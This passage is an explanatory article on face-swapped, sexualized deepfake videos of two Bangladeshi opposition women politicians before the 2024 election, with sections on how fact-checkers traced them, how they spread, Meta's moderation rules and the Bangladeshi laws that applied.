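# Sexualized deepfakes of women opposition politicians around Bangladesh's 2024 election

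## What did the fake videos show, and who reported them?

In the months before Bangladesh's general election of 7 January 2024, social media users shared faked videos of two women from the country's main opposition party, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP). News reports describe videos showing Rumeen Farhana in a bikini and Nipun Roy Chowdhury in a swimming pool. These were deepfakes, which are videos, images or audio made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. The fake of Roy that fact-checkers have documented best was a face swap, in which one person's face replaces another's in existing footage. The other videos were probably face swaps too.

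### The election and the two women

The Awami League, led by Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina, had governed Bangladesh since 2009. In 2011 it scrapped the rule that a neutral caretaker government must hold office during elections. The BNP wanted the rule restored, but Hasina refused, and the BNP boycotted the 2024 election, as it had in 2014. The Awami League won 224 of the 300 directly elected seats. Official turnout was about 42 percent, a figure critics dispute. In December 2023, Parkin's Financial Times article *Deepfakes for $24 a month* reported thousands of arrests among opposition leaders and activists, which critics saw as an attempt to rig the result.

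Because of the boycott, neither Farhana nor Roy was a candidate, so fake videos of them could only damage their reputations or their party's. Deepfakes of candidates could affect the vote more directly. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM reported that, on the eve of the poll, deepfakes seemed to show two independent candidates, Abdullah Nahid Nigar and Beauty Begum, announcing their withdrawal, which would tell their supporters that there was nobody left to vote for. The two clips of Farhana and Roy that have firm dates are from May and July 2023, months before the Election Commission announced the election schedule on 15 November.

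Farhana, whose first name also appears as Rumin, is a barrister and was the BNP's assistant secretary for international affairs. She entered parliament in May 2019 through one of the 50 seats reserved for women, which the directly elected members fill by vote. She was the only woman among the BNP's seven members, and she resigned on 11 December 2022. *Rumeen Farhana on politics, purpose, and the fight ahead in Bangladesh* (2026), a Global Voices profile, describes her as the unmistakable face of the BNP in the Awami League years and often the only member willing to challenge the ruling party in the chamber. Roy, who was less well known abroad, sat on the BNP's Central Executive Committee.

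### How a face swap is made and exposed

A face swap puts the target's face onto footage of someone else. Software finds the face in each frame and estimates its position, angle, expression and lighting. A model trained on photographs of the target then draws the target's face in the same pose, and the software blends the edges into the surrounding skin. The body, clothes, room and movements stay as they were in the original footage. By 2023, consumer apps could do this from a single photograph, and there are thousands of images of anyone who appears regularly on television.

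The method's weakness is that it needs original footage, which is usually online. A fact-checker can look for it by running still frames from the suspect clip through a reverse image search, which looks for matching pictures regardless of their captions. Newschecker did this with a dance video that supposedly showed the Bangladeshi actress Prarthana Dighi, and found the same dance in a music video that the label Zee Music had released on 8 October 2023. Kulsum (2024), writing for the site Logically Facts, debunked a clip much closer to the Farhana case, which appeared to show the Indian actress Rashmika Mandanna in a red bikini. The footage came from the Instagram account of a Colombian model.

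To tell which of two matching videos is the fake, a fact-checker needs to know who posted the other version and when. A post by a record label, a studio with a cast list or the performer is usually enough to identify the original. In 2024, a fake video circulated that showed Farhana on a Dhaka expressway. Tabasum's *Barrister Rumeen Farhana Falls Victim to Another Deepfake Video* matched it to a reel that a singer had posted on her own page on 1 May to promote a song.

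Finding the original video is also better evidence than a score from detection software. Sabhanaz Rashid Diya, a former Meta executive who founded the think-tank Tech Global Institute, told Parkin that reliable detection tools were lacking and that off-the-shelf ones did especially badly with material in languages other than English. The original can also show whether a video is a face swap or a cheapfake, a misleading clip that needs no AI. In September 2024, for example, Facebook users shared a dance video and claimed it showed the student leader Nusrat Tabassum. In a 2025 statement carried by Dhaka Stream, BanglaFact, the fact-checking team of the Press Institute of Bangladesh, said the dancer was a content creator from West Bengal. BanglaFact mentions a false claim about who was dancing but no face swap.

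### The clips of 2023

The clip of Roy has the strongest evidence behind it. It surfaced on 30 July 2023 and spread through several Facebook posts and reels. In *Deepfake videos of politicians spreading on Facebook*, Toma, a researcher at the Bangladeshi fact-checking outlet Dismislab, traced it to a web series scene in which someone had replaced the Indian actress Sohini Sarkar's face with Roy's. The web series version is clearly the original, because the cast of a series is known. Toma does not name the series or the face-swapping tool, describe the scene, or mention a swimming pool.

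The dated clip of Farhana is from 18 May 2023. The Facebook page Bangla News Point shared it with a caption placing it in 2013, "When she was a student". The caption may have made the fake more believable, since viewers who would not expect this kind of video from a senior politician might accept it from a student. This account is second-hand. Tabasum, also of Dismislab, mentions the clip a year later while debunking the expressway video, and notes that several fact-checking organisations had reported on the clip at the time. Tabasum calls it a deepfake but does not identify the source footage or describe what Farhana appears to be wearing or doing.

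The evidence is much thinner for the two clips that made the news abroad. Context, the news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, reported in December 2023 that deepfakes of "Rumin Farhana in a bikini and Nipun Roy in a swimming pool" had emerged ahead of the election. It gave no dates for the videos and did not identify the pages that had posted them, the original footage or any fact-checker. The Associated Press dated the bikini video to 2023 but gave no other details that would help identify it.

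It is unclear whether there are four clips or two that people have described differently, but there is a case for two. Each woman has one fake that fact-checkers caught in 2023 and one that the foreign press described at the end of that year. An academic whom Context interviewed in January 2024 said that the bikini and pool videos had been "debunked quickly", which implies that fact-checks of them exist. A web series could easily include a pool scene. Toma also mentions in the article on Roy that fact-checkers had earlier exposed a similar video of Farhana, and a reporter looking for Bangladeshi examples that winter would probably have started from fact-checks like these.

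The match is uncertain, however, because no report that describes the bikini or the pool also identifies the source footage or the caption. Context also wrote in December that the videos "have emerged", which suggests something more recent than May, though reporters sometimes use the phrase loosely. The match is especially uncertain for Farhana because she was targeted repeatedly, so a fact-check of "the Farhana deepfake" could be about any of several videos. Dismislab and BanglaFact list further deepfakes of her from April, May and June 2024, mostly dance videos, and BanglaFact's list, as reported by Dhaka Stream, does not include the 2023 clips.

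The pool clip and the Sohini Sarkar clip seem more likely than not to be the same, but this evidence doesn't settle the question. It is closer to a guess that the bikini clip and the student-days clip are the same. An archived copy of the May post or the name of the web series would probably be enough to decide. Until then, the count is at least two clips and perhaps four, and it is not established that Dismislab traced the bikini video or that the swimming pool footage shows Sarkar.

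### Why a bikini was enough

Tech experts cited by Context say more than 90 percent of deepfake videos online are pornographic. The clips of Farhana and Roy, as reporters describe them, are not, but they are still sexualized deepfakes, a term that covers any deepfake presenting someone in a sexual or immodest way without consent. In many countries, holiday footage of a politician in a bikini would bring her only brief mockery. But Bangladesh is a Muslim-majority country where much of the public expects women to dress modestly, so the same footage amounts to an accusation about her character.

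It is one of many such accusations. In a separate piece, Toma describes faked or mislabelled pictures of women leaders at parties, in nightclubs or drinking alcohol, and has seen them used against women of both main parties. None of these pictures are pornographic, and a man's political career could survive most of them. Toma links their effect to the country's conservatism and the small number of women in its politics. Researchers call this gendered disinformation, meaning false or distorted content that uses sexual or moral stereotypes to attack people, mostly women. A writer in The Daily Star, a Dhaka newspaper, calls it "political pornification" and draws on a study by the National Democratic Institute, an American organisation that promotes democracy abroad. The recurring portrayals of women politicians in that study include stupid, devious and oversexed, and each implies that the woman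 is unfit for public life.

Forgers also made deepfakes of men in the same party. In one, Tarique Rahman, then the BNP's exiled leader, seems to suggest keeping quiet about Gaza so as not to annoy the United States. In another, Rashed Iqbal Khan, acting president of the party's student wing, gives his age as 47, which would mean he was lying, since official records put his birth in 1987. These fakes use words to misrepresent a political position and a man's honesty, while the women's fakes, as far as anyone has described them, depend on clothing and setting. A handful of clips is too few to establish a general pattern. Party also mattered. Tech Global Institute found that BNP women were targets ten times more often than Awami League women around the vote, according to Prothom Alo's *Women politicians attacked more on Facebook*.

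Debunking may not fully repair this kind of damage. Nighat Dad, who founded the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan, told Context that people may question a woman's integrity even when they can tell that the image is fake. Dad works with such cases, but no measurement of Bangladeshi viewers backs up her view. It does fit how this type of smear works. Publishing a birth year settles a false claim about someone's age, but people remember an image of a woman in a bikini even after it is corrected, and those who wanted to mock her can keep sharing it.

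### What the press reported

Context ran two stories. The Japan Times (2023) reprinted the first, and the reprint dates it to 14 December 2023. The story opens with an unnamed "Bangladeshi politician filmed in a bikini", a Bollywood star and a young Pakistani woman, then mentions "lust, vitriol" and an alleged murder. It names Farhana and Roy further down. The alleged murder is unrelated to Bangladesh. It took place in Pakistan's Kohistan province, where relatives allegedly shot an 18-year-old woman dead after a picture of her with a man, which police say was doctored, went viral.

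The second Context story, published in January 2024 shortly before the vote, names both women again in almost the same words. It adds comments from Sayeed Al-Zaman, who teaches journalism at Jahangirnagar University near Dhaka. He said that the videos were still circulating despite the quick debunking and that even poor-quality deepfakes were misleading people. He also said the government did not seem concerned. The information ministry did not respond to Context's request for comment. Rina Chandran wrote both stories, so they should count as one source for what the clips showed.

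Separate reporting by the Associated Press gives some support for the account of Farhana's case. In March 2024, *AI is supercharging election disinformation worldwide* (Swenson and Chan, 2024) reported that a viral video falsely depicting her in a bikini had caused outrage the year before. Unlike the other coverage, the article quotes Farhana herself: "They trust whatever they see on Facebook." It does not mention Roy and gives no figures for the outrage. It also calls Farhana an opposition lawmaker, which was out of date because she had left parliament before 2023 began. The reports also disagree about how convincing the bikini video was. Swenson and Chan use it to illustrate how "low-quality AI fakes" can work where media literacy is poor, whereas Context's first story called its examples credible and convincing.

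In the Financial Times story, Parkin names neither Farhana nor Roy and describes no sexualized clip. The story is easy to confuse with Context's first one because both appeared in December 2023 and covered deepfakes and the Bangladeshi election. Parkin's examples are the Rahman and Khan fakes and a bogus news segment, posted on X in September 2023, in which an AI-generated anchor accuses American diplomats of meddling in the election. The makers of that segment used a commercial service that costs as little as $24 a month. Meta took down the Rahman video after the newspaper asked about it, but that doesn't show what happened to any video of Farhana or Roy.

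Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury, who runs the Bangladeshi research firm Digitally Right, said in Parkin's story that AI disinformation was still at an experimental stage and that most of the false material came from ordinary photo and video editing. Sumon Rahman, a fact-checker and media researcher in Dhaka, made a similar point to BOOM after the vote, saying that the boycott had made the election uncompetitive and so removed the incentive to spend money on deepfakes. BOOM's round-up of Bangladeshi examples leaves out both women, which suggests that the clips received little attention in coverage of election deepfakes even at the time.

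International trackers are not much help. The introduction to WIRED's tracker of AI in the 2024 elections mentions the use of AI to humiliate female politicians, but this is too general to count as a report of this case. *Spitting Images*, a map of election deepfakes from the German Marshall Fund, an American think-tank, begins on 1 September 2023, and the two clips with known dates are older.

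## How did the videos spread, and who was behind them?

No published evidence identifies the people who made the fake videos of Farhana and Roy. More is known about how such videos spread, mainly because Dismislab searched the posts of a Facebook page that repeatedly posted about Farhana.

### Bangla News Point

The page, Bangla News Point, posted the "student" clip of Farhana in May 2023. When Tabasum searched the page by keyword a year later, she found five false posts about Farhana: three deepfakes, a reel that distorted one of her statements, and a rumour. One of the newer deepfakes, posted on 29 April 2024, put Farhana's face on footage of the Bollywood actress Madhuri Dixit dancing. The other was the expressway video of May 2024, made from a singer's promotional reel.

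Both of the 2024 fakes came months after the election, so they cannot have affected it. Audience figures are available for the expressway video, but Tabasum gives none for the student clip. The expressway video passed 3.5 million views and drew more than 33,000 reactions, nearly twice the 17,500 for the singer's video it was made from. These figures don't show how many people were fooled, because one person can account for several views, a reaction can be a laughing face or a like, and some viewers may simply have enjoyed the song.

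Other users also shared the expressway video. Tabasum links to copies on three profiles and three pages, but does not establish which copy came first, who runs Bangla News Point, or whether its administrators made the fakes or found them elsewhere. BanglaFact's list, in Dhaka Stream, includes an April 2024 deepfake in which Farhana supposedly dances for joy after a video call with Tarique Rahman. This may be the Dixit clip under a different description.

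Pages with names that sound like news outlets were a common source of false stories at the time. Rahman, Dip and colleagues (2024) studied falsehoods that four fact-checking organisations had debunked between 15 November 2023 and election day, and tried to trace where each had appeared. Self-described news or media pages that existed only on Facebook made up 44 percent of the channels, private accounts 32 percent, and pages impersonating politicians and other people 22 percent. Very few were verified accounts or pages. These shares are rough because some channels had disappeared after the fact-checks.

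### The Tech Global Institute study

Tech Global Institute published the largest study of gendered abuse around the election, *From homophobia to assault* by Baksh and colleagues, on 11 June 2024. The Prothom Alo article on attacks against women politicians and Faiaz's 2025 Daily Star article, *Disinformation campaigns target women and minorities in Bangladesh*, both report its main figures and agree on the main totals.

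The researchers collected public posts from Facebook pages and groups between December 2022 and 15 January 2024. (Prothom Alo misprints the starting year as "202", but it is probably 2022 because the article describes a trend running through 2023.) Automatic keyword filters worked badly because Bangladeshis often mix Bengali and English in one sentence. Instead, the team built a growing list of harmful terms, which experts reviewed.

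The researchers classed about 1,400 of roughly 25,000 posts as gendered attacks. About 70 percent of the attacks were sexual, such as calling a woman a sex worker. Another 18.6 percent targeted religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, and 10 percent concerned behaviour such as drinking or late-night parties. The researchers counted 1,887 attacks on 51 people, which is more than the number of posts, presumably because one post can contain attacks on several people.

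Prothom Alo's list of the ten most-targeted women contains eleven names. Eight, including Farhana and Roy, are BNP politicians or relatives of the party's chairperson, Khaleda Zia. The other three are Hasina, the singer and former Awami League MP Momtaz Begum, and Helena Jahangir, whom the Awami League had expelled from a party committee. Farhana and Shama Obaid, a BNP organising secretary, together account for 345 posts, about a quarter of the gendered attacks. More than 150 posts were about two of Khaleda Zia's granddaughters, neither of whom was active in politics. Prothom Alo gives no separate number for Roy.

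Men were targets too, often of slurs on their masculinity. About 200 posts concerned Tarique Rahman. In Faiaz's article, 93 percent of the attacks hit people outside the Awami League, but that figure includes men, journalists and independent analysts, so it does not measure attacks on BNP women alone. The tenfold gap between BNP and Awami League women is more relevant, and it is striking because the Awami League had far more women in parliament and so more potential targets.

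Attacks on women were most frequent from February to August 2023, fell between September and November, rose again in December and dropped in January. The clips of Farhana and Roy with known dates are from May and July, during the first peak, and Context first reported on the bikini and pool videos during the December rise. The timing is consistent with the videos being part of a wider wave of abuse. It doesn't show that one group planned the wave, since months of street protests and arrests would have made political argument more heated anyway.

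The way the posts appeared is better evidence of coordination. The researchers found 300 identical posts on different pages and groups, and some pages shared material within seconds of its publication. People rarely copy each other that quickly by chance, so a single operator or an automated tool probably ran several of these pages. About 700 pages posed as news outlets or community organisations, and 137 claimed a link to a political party. Those claims don't reliably show who ran a page, because pages that seemed to back one party often spread material that helped another. According to Prothom Alo, fact-checkers found that most of the shared content favoured the ruling party.

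Faiaz adds that the identical posts often contained altered images or deepfake videos. Prothom Alo mentions deepfakes only in a general list of methods, alongside trolling, misusing intimate photographs and publishing personal details. Neither reports that a video of Farhana or Roy was among the identical posts.

### How many deepfakes were there?

The Tech Global Institute figures can't be used to determine how the videos spread or who was behind them, because they combine written insults, edited photographs and deepfakes. For the same reason, the 70 percent should not be read as a share of deepfakes, or the 345 posts as fake videos of Obaid and Farhana. *Targeted for Speaking Out* (Shuchy and Uddin, 2026) cites the study among earlier work that mostly counts abusive content, and draws on interviews with 25 women activists about how such attacks affected them.

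The study may have missed some of the deepfakes. A list of harmful terms is good at finding posts that call a woman a prostitute, but the known captions on Farhana's fakes contain no insults. One says that she was a student, and another that she was making a TikTok video. Unless the researchers also searched by name or image, they could have missed posts like these. They did not collect posts from private profiles or closed groups, and the fakes of April to June 2024 appeared after the collection period.

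Rahman and colleagues found three deepfake videos among 157 separate falsehoods that fact-checkers debunked in the last eight weeks before the vote, or 1.9 percent, and called the ones they saw amateurish. They do not say whom the three videos showed. If two were the fake videos of candidates withdrawing on the eve of the poll, at most one showed Farhana or Roy. That would make it less likely that the bikini and pool videos were both new in December, and slightly more likely that they were the clips fact-checkers had caught months earlier. But Dismislab was not among the four fact-checking organisations whose work Rahman and colleagues used, so a fake that only Dismislab had checked would be missing from their count.

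Their results also seem to conflict with Tech Global Institute's on who the victims were, but the two studies measure different things. Rahman and colleagues found that the Awami League was the most-targeted party, at 24 percent of the falsehoods, while all the opposition parties together came to almost 22 percent. They name four BNP leaders as targets, including Farhana. They counted each debunked claim once, however many people shared it, and most of the claims were about things like invented American sanctions or quarrels within a party. Tech Global Institute counted individual abusive posts. The Awami League may well have faced more false stories while women in the BNP faced far more sexual abuse.

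The treatment of Hasina fits this reading. Tech Global Institute recorded 45 gendered attacks on her and 223 posts that presented her favourably. The Daily Star's *Women and politics in the disinformation era* describes a false video from November 2023 that added jeering to footage of her visit to Medina in Saudi Arabia. The video was meant to make her look unpopular and did not target her body or clothes.

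### Meta's takedown

The strongest evidence of an organised operation comes from Meta, which owns Facebook. In May 2024, its *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) reported that Meta had removed 50 accounts and 98 pages in Bangladesh for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, the company's term for networks of accounts that work together and hide who runs them. About 3.4 million accounts followed at least one of the pages.

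The operators used fake accounts to run the pages. Some pages posed as invented news outlets, such as Dhaka Television and London Bangla News, and others used the names of real ones. A few had "BNP" in their names but posted material against the party. The network also had websites and accounts on YouTube, X, TikTok and Telegram. The operators posted in a regular shift pattern, from 1 p.m. to 3 a.m. Dhaka time, and noticeably less on Fridays, the weekly day off, which suggests that this was their job.

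Meta's investigators found links to "individuals associated with" the Awami League and the Centre for Research and Information (CRI), the party's research wing, but did not say that the party ordered or paid for the work. Mohammad Ali Arafat, then the state minister for information, objected that Meta had offered no specific evidence, according to Prothom Alo's *Misleading information on Facebook, 'affiliation' with ruling party*. The party's web team made the same complaint in a statement carried by the news agency UNB. The complaint was fair, because Meta published a list of websites and accounts but not the evidence behind the link. Still, Meta can see account data that outsiders can't, and its finding deserves more weight than a denial from the people it concerns.

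Nothing in Meta's account connects this network to the sexualized videos. Franklin and colleagues describe posts about the election, alleged BNP corruption and the BNP's role in violence, plus praise for the government. Their summary of the network's posts does not mention sexual content, deepfakes, Farhana or Roy. The omission proves little, because the summary is only a few lines long and Meta acts against such networks for their behaviour rather than their content. The same report says that Meta had not seen the covert operations it investigates use photo-realistic AI media of politicians "as a broader trend". This does not rule out isolated cases, but it gives no support to the idea that deepfakes were central to the operation.

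Bangla News Point was probably not one of the 98 pages. Meta removed those in the first quarter of 2024, according to Prothom Alo's *Facebook removes accounts linked to Awami League*, but Bangla News Point was posting fakes of Farhana in late April and May. It also still had its post from May 2023, which it would normally have lost if Meta had removed the page and someone had rebuilt it. The people behind the 98 pages could also have run Bangla News Point without Meta detecting it, but there is no evidence that they did.

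Press coverage makes it easy to connect the deepfakes with the network Meta took down. Global Voices, in *Bangladesh* (2024), mentions explicit AI-generated videos of women leaders and then discusses the takedown, but does not claim that the network made the videos. It also names a CRI coordinator as part of the network. Meta's text names no individual, although its list of accounts includes an X handle. Neither publication links the coordinator to a video of Farhana or Roy.

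### Who had a motive?

Suspicion of Awami League supporters is reasonable, because the fakes hurt their opponents and the party was better equipped to fight online. Badiul Alam Majumdar, secretary of the citizens' group Sujan, told Prothom Alo that the Awami League had created a separate workforce to monitor social media before the election, while arrests and court cases left the BNP in disarray. Aman, of Dismislab, later uncovered 1,369 fake Facebook accounts that had posted more than 21,000 comments in the Awami League's favour, many of them on BNP pages. The comments were text, so they show that somebody ran a large operation for the party's benefit, but not that the operation produced videos.

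In one case, in the autumn of 2023, the Awami League's student wing used its verified page to post edited pictures of Mirza Fakhrul Islam Alamgir, the BNP's secretary-general, wearing sarees and bangles. Toma explains in *Weaponizing gendered attack and sexuality* that the joke was based on a fake quotation, already debunked by fact-checkers, in which he promised to wear bangles if the BNP failed to topple the government. The student wing deleted the post after criticism, but another page kept circulating the pictures as paid political advertisements. People with an official role in the party's campaign were therefore willing to publish doctored, gendered images of an opponent openly. But their target was a man, and Toma doesn't suggest that they made deepfakes of women.

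BanglaFact's June 2025 count is limited evidence against a purely partisan explanation. Its 27 false and objectionable items concern seven women. Only three items, all about Farhana, date from before the July 2024 uprising that brought Hasina down, and the other 24 came after the Awami League had lost power. But BanglaFact chose mostly women who became prominent because of the uprising, so it was unlikely to find many earlier items about them. The count therefore cannot show that abuse increased, or that Farhana was the only victim before July 2024. It also includes no Awami League politicians, even though DigiBangla Tech's *Falsehoods and Female Figures* (2025) introduces it by saying that women aligned with the former ruling party were disproportionately affected.

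Money is another possible motive. In a later article, Tabasum describes a Facebook profile that used a woman activist's name without her involvement, posted deepfakes of her and earned money through Stars, a feature that lets viewers tip creators. For anyone running a page like that, 3.5 million views would be valuable, whatever their politics. The prospect of such income could explain why the dance videos of Farhana kept appearing after the election, but Tabasum does not report whether Bangla News Point earned anything from them.

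## What did Facebook do, and what could the women do in law?

Nobody has identified the makers of the fake videos, so the most direct remedy for Farhana and Roy was to have Facebook take the videos down. Facebook flagged some of the fakes of Farhana and missed others. Existing offences in Bangladeshi law might have covered the videos, but the police who would have investigated answered to the government both women opposed.

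### Which of Meta's rules covered the clips?

In January 2024, Context quoted Meta as aiming to remove synthetic media when the "manipulation is not apparent and could mislead". A convincing bikini clip would meet that description. But the rule Meta had published in January 2020 was narrower, covering only AI-made video likely to make viewers think someone had said words they never said. Reporters describe clothes and a setting in the clips of Farhana and Roy but mention no speech, so Meta could probably have left them up without breaking this rule. The rule fit the fake of Tarique Rahman talking about Gaza much better.

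Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews the company's moderation decisions, criticised this gap in February 2024, a month after the Bangladeshi election. The case concerned an altered video of President Joe Biden, and the Board told Meta to cover fake actions as well as fake speech.

The rule on intimate images shared without consent also fit poorly. It applied to people who were nude or nearly nude, engaged in sexual activity or posing sexually, and only if the imagery was private or non-commercial. A moderator could easily decide that a bikini was not near-nudity. The only source footage Dismislab traced in 2023, for the fake of Roy, came from a commercial web series.

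Meta's harassment rules came closest to covering these clips. From October 2021 they banned derogatory, sexualized edited images of anyone, including politicians, whether or not the images fooled viewers. But a moderator had to recognise the clip as sexualized and derogatory. One who didn't know Bangladesh might have seen only a woman on holiday and missed the attack on her character that a moderator familiar with the country would probably have seen.

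Facebook also gave politicians less protection from ordinary abuse. Researchers at Tech Global Institute told Prothom Alo that it was slow to remove attacks on women partly because it treats criticism of public figures as free speech and does not distinguish between men and women. This is reasonable for insults about a politician's policies, but it does not account for smears that do far more damage to a woman than to a man.

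Facebook could put a warning on a fake even if it broke none of these rules. Meta pays outside fact-checkers to rate posts, and when they rate one as false or altered, Facebook normally adds a warning and shows the post to fewer people. A face-swapped bikini clip clearly counts as altered, but a fact-checker in the programme has to rate it first. Even then, the post stays online and people can still share it.

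### Three flags on five posts

The best record of what Facebook did is Tabasum's mid-2024 check of the page Bangla News Point. Facebook had flagged three of the page's five false posts about Farhana: two deepfakes and the rumour. It had not flagged the deepfake made from Madhuri Dixit's dance. By elimination, the flagged deepfakes were the "student" clip of May 2023 and the expressway video, and the other unflagged post was the reel that distorted Farhana's words.

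Several organisations had already published fact-checks of that reel, but Facebook still did not flag it. The fact-checkers may have been outside Meta's programme, or may not have rated that copy. Facebook also did not deal with everything on the page, even after repeated fakes of the same woman. Tabasum could still find all five posts, including the student clip a year after it was published.

It is unclear how much the flags helped, because Tabasum does not say when Facebook added them. A warning in the first hours after a post does far more good than one months later. The expressway video had a flag and 3.5 million views by the time she wrote, but some or all of those views may have come before the flag. She also checked only one page's posts about Farhana, so her findings can't show how Facebook handled the fake of Roy.

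The BNP's experience was worse. AKM Wahiduzzaman, a party official, told Parkin that the party had asked Meta to remove anti-opposition deepfakes and that "most of the time they don't bother to reply". He is an interested party, and his account includes no count of requests and no mention of Farhana or Roy. Meta removed the fake of Rahman after the Financial Times asked about it, which lends his account some support, since Meta was evidently able to act once somebody there looked at the video.

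That removal does not prove that Meta responds only to journalists. The Rahman video contained fabricated speech, which the 2020 rule covered, and Parkin does not say whether the BNP had reported it. If the party had reported it and received no reply, that would be strong evidence that its complaints were going unread. Meta could more easily have refused a request to remove the bikini clip, even if a newspaper had backed it.

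### Why moderation was weak

Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury of Digitally Right told Parkin that how much attention a platform gives a country depends on the country's importance as a market. Diya, who had worked at Meta, added that the large platforms had concentrated on AI in political advertising. Google and Meta had recently announced that campaigns would have to disclose digitally altered adverts. Adverts are a smaller part of political communication in Bangladesh, and Diya called the remedies "very western-centric". Her criticism fits this case because the known fakes of Farhana and Roy spread as ordinary posts and reels, which a disclosure rule for adverts would not cover.

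Language was another weakness in Facebook's moderation. Fowzia Afroz, Tech Global Institute's chief of staff, told Prothom Alo that users put stars, hashes or slashes between the letters of vulgar words and that Facebook's algorithm failed to recognise the result as abuse. In *Countering online hate speech in Bangladesh needs a collective response* (June 2026), the United Nations' resident coordinator in Bangladesh, Flore-Smereczniak, was still asking technology companies to invest in moderating Bangla content. Weak language moderation explains missed insults better than missed face swaps, because the captions on the known fakes of Farhana contain no slurs to disguise, and a swapped face looks the same whatever the caption's language.

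There are also two conflicting accounts of how the law affected Meta. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the digital rights group Access Now told Context that India, Indonesia and Bangladesh had passed laws to police online content and penalise platforms, and that the platforms were "holding their punches" as a result. In June 2026 Bangladesh's home minister, Salahuddin Ahmed, told parliament that Meta often ignored Bangladesh's requests because nothing in the law obliged it to remove offensive content, according to *Govt to amend cyber security act to check misinformation* (2026), a report by the state news agency BSS.

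The Bengali-language newspaper Naya Diganta quotes the minister as saying that Meta itself told officials that Bangladesh did not have a proper law. Both accounts could be partly right, since a company can fear a government's powers in general and still refuse individual requests that it has no duty to meet. But the minister was arguing for a new law at the time and was reporting Meta's position second-hand. Neither explanation accounts for the silence the BNP described, because Meta did not need a legal order to enforce its own rules when a victim's party complained.

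### Labels instead of removal

In April 2024, a few months after the election, Meta announced that it would label AI-made content more widely and that from July it would stop removing videos merely because someone had manipulated them. It would still remove fakes that broke another rule, such as the one on harassment. Under the new policy, Meta might label a fake like the bikini clip, but it had no new grounds for removing it.

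In July 2024, the Oversight Board ruled on AI-made nude images of two women in public life, one Indian and one American. It found that both images broke Meta's harassment rule. Meta had already removed the American image. A user had reported the Indian one, but the report closed automatically without a review, and Meta removed the image only after the Board chose the case. Meta said it had added the American image to a bank of known violations because of press reports, and that there had been none about the Indian image. The removal of the Rahman video fits the same pattern of press coverage prompting action.

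The Board asked Meta to move the ban into its rules on sexual exploitation and to base it on consent instead of whether an image was "derogatory". A consent test would help with images like the ones in that case, but it would not settle whether a bikini counts as sexual.

The labels were unreliable by the next election. Abrar and Islam, in *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules*, collected everything published from 1 to 15 January 2026 by 21 Facebook pages and profiles that regularly posted AI videos. Of the 576 AI videos on Facebook, 60 percent carried no label. Sometimes a page had labels on some of its AI videos but not others. The labels appeared only in the main Facebook app, not on computers or in Facebook Lite, a version for cheap phones and slow connections.

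YouTube and TikTok labeled a smaller share of their videos. About 94 percent of the 181 YouTube videos in the study had no label, and none of the 50 TikTok videos had one. Dismislab chose pages already known for AI content, and most of the videos it describes showed invented citizens endorsing a party, so the figures do not measure how Meta treats sexualized fakes. A label can only correct a false belief, so if Nighat Dad is right that people question a woman's integrity even when they know an image is fake, a label on the bikini clip would have left much of the damage in place.

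### The laws in force in 2023

Bangladesh had no law specifically against deepfakes when the clips appeared, but several more general laws might have applied, including the Pornography Control Act of 2012. The Act's definition of pornography covers obscene gestures and half-naked dancing on video, if the material is arousing and has no artistic or educational value. Using pornography to damage someone's dignity and distributing it online each carry up to five years in prison.

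A prosecutor could have argued that the bikini clip met this definition. The defence would have had good grounds to reply that swimwear is not nudity and that a scene from a web series has some claim to artistic value. Parliament also seems to have had real recordings in mind. *Pornography Control Act 2012; Possibilities and Problems*, a commentary by the law firm S Hossain and Associates, says the act responded to people filming sexual behaviour and using the clips to blackmail, cheat or defame women. The Daily Star says the act's offences include producing pornography, forcing or inducing people to take part in it, and capturing images. Nobody filmed Farhana or Roy for these clips, and whoever swapped in their faces probably started with lawful footage.

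The laws on online speech fit better. The Cyber Security Act made it an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, to publish information online to humiliate someone while knowing it was false or offensive. Defamation carried a fine. Neither offence required nudity, and a face swap presented as real footage of a politician is clearly false.

However, Parliament passed the act in September 2023, after the two clips with firm dates, which are from May and July. Its predecessor, the Digital Security Act of 2018, was still in force then and had similar offences and harsher penalties. The new act would have applied to anyone who reposted the videos that winter. A complaint was therefore legally possible throughout the period.

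### Why a complaint was unattractive

Both acts had a reputation for being used against people like Farhana and Roy. ARTICLE 19 (2025), a free-expression group, reports that the Digital Security Act was criticized as a tool for suppressing dissent and targeting the political opposition, and that the Cyber Security Act kept several of its disputed provisions. Amnesty International's *Repackaging Repression* (2024), as its title suggests, treats the new act as a continuation of the old one's repression. An opposition politician who used these laws would have relied on powers her own party wanted curbed.

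She would also have needed the police to support her. Badiul Alam Majumdar told Prothom Alo that enforcement was weak and that people in power could use the law against the opposition more easily than the opposition could use it against them. With thousands of opposition activists under arrest that winter, BNP members had little reason to expect a sympathetic hearing. Officials showed little interest in public either. The internet regulator, like the information ministry, did not respond when Parkin, a reporter, asked what it was doing about online misinformation.

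Afroz told Prothom Alo that every law had some provision for preventing violence against women but that implementation was weak. She wanted a review of how well the existing laws served women, rather than new legislation. Her view fits the evidence from 2023 better than the idea that no law applied.

Women facing online abuse could seek help from a dedicated police service. *Digitally Exposed* (Chowdhury, 2025), a study for the Bangladeshi rights group VOICE, reports that 60,808 women sought the service's help between its launch in 2020 and May 2024. Of the complaints, 41 percent were about the release of personal data, 18 percent about hacked Facebook accounts and 17 percent about blackmail. Deepfakes are not a separate category, although the police may have filed some under impersonation or cyberbullying. The total shows heavy demand, but without figures for investigations or convictions,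 readers cannot tell whether complaining worked.

Anonymous accounts made any case harder, but the police could sometimes trace them. Chowdhury describes a January 2025 case in which Facebook and Google helped police in Tangail trace accounts that had spread pornographic edits of local teachers and students. The police arrested a schoolgirl, but she and her family denied the accusation and said that other people had misused her own photographs to make the videos, so tracing the accounts did not settle who was responsible. The accused was easier to identify in the case that Farzana Sithi, an activist, filed with the police in March 2025, because he had threatened her on a Facebook livestream under his own name.

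Complaining could also bring more abuse. In March 2025 a Dhaka University student received rape and death threats after bringing a case against a man who had harassed her over her clothes, and she dropped it. She accused the police of disclosing her personal details. The harassment happened in the street and under a different government, but a woman in public life would have had at least as much reason to fear such threats.

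It is unclear whether Farhana or Roy went to the police. Neither Tabasum nor Context mentions a complaint by either woman, but both were writing about the videos rather than any legal response, so the omission is only weak evidence that there was no complaint. It does not show that the women chose not to complain or that the police turned them away.

### The 2025 ordinance and the 2026 election rules

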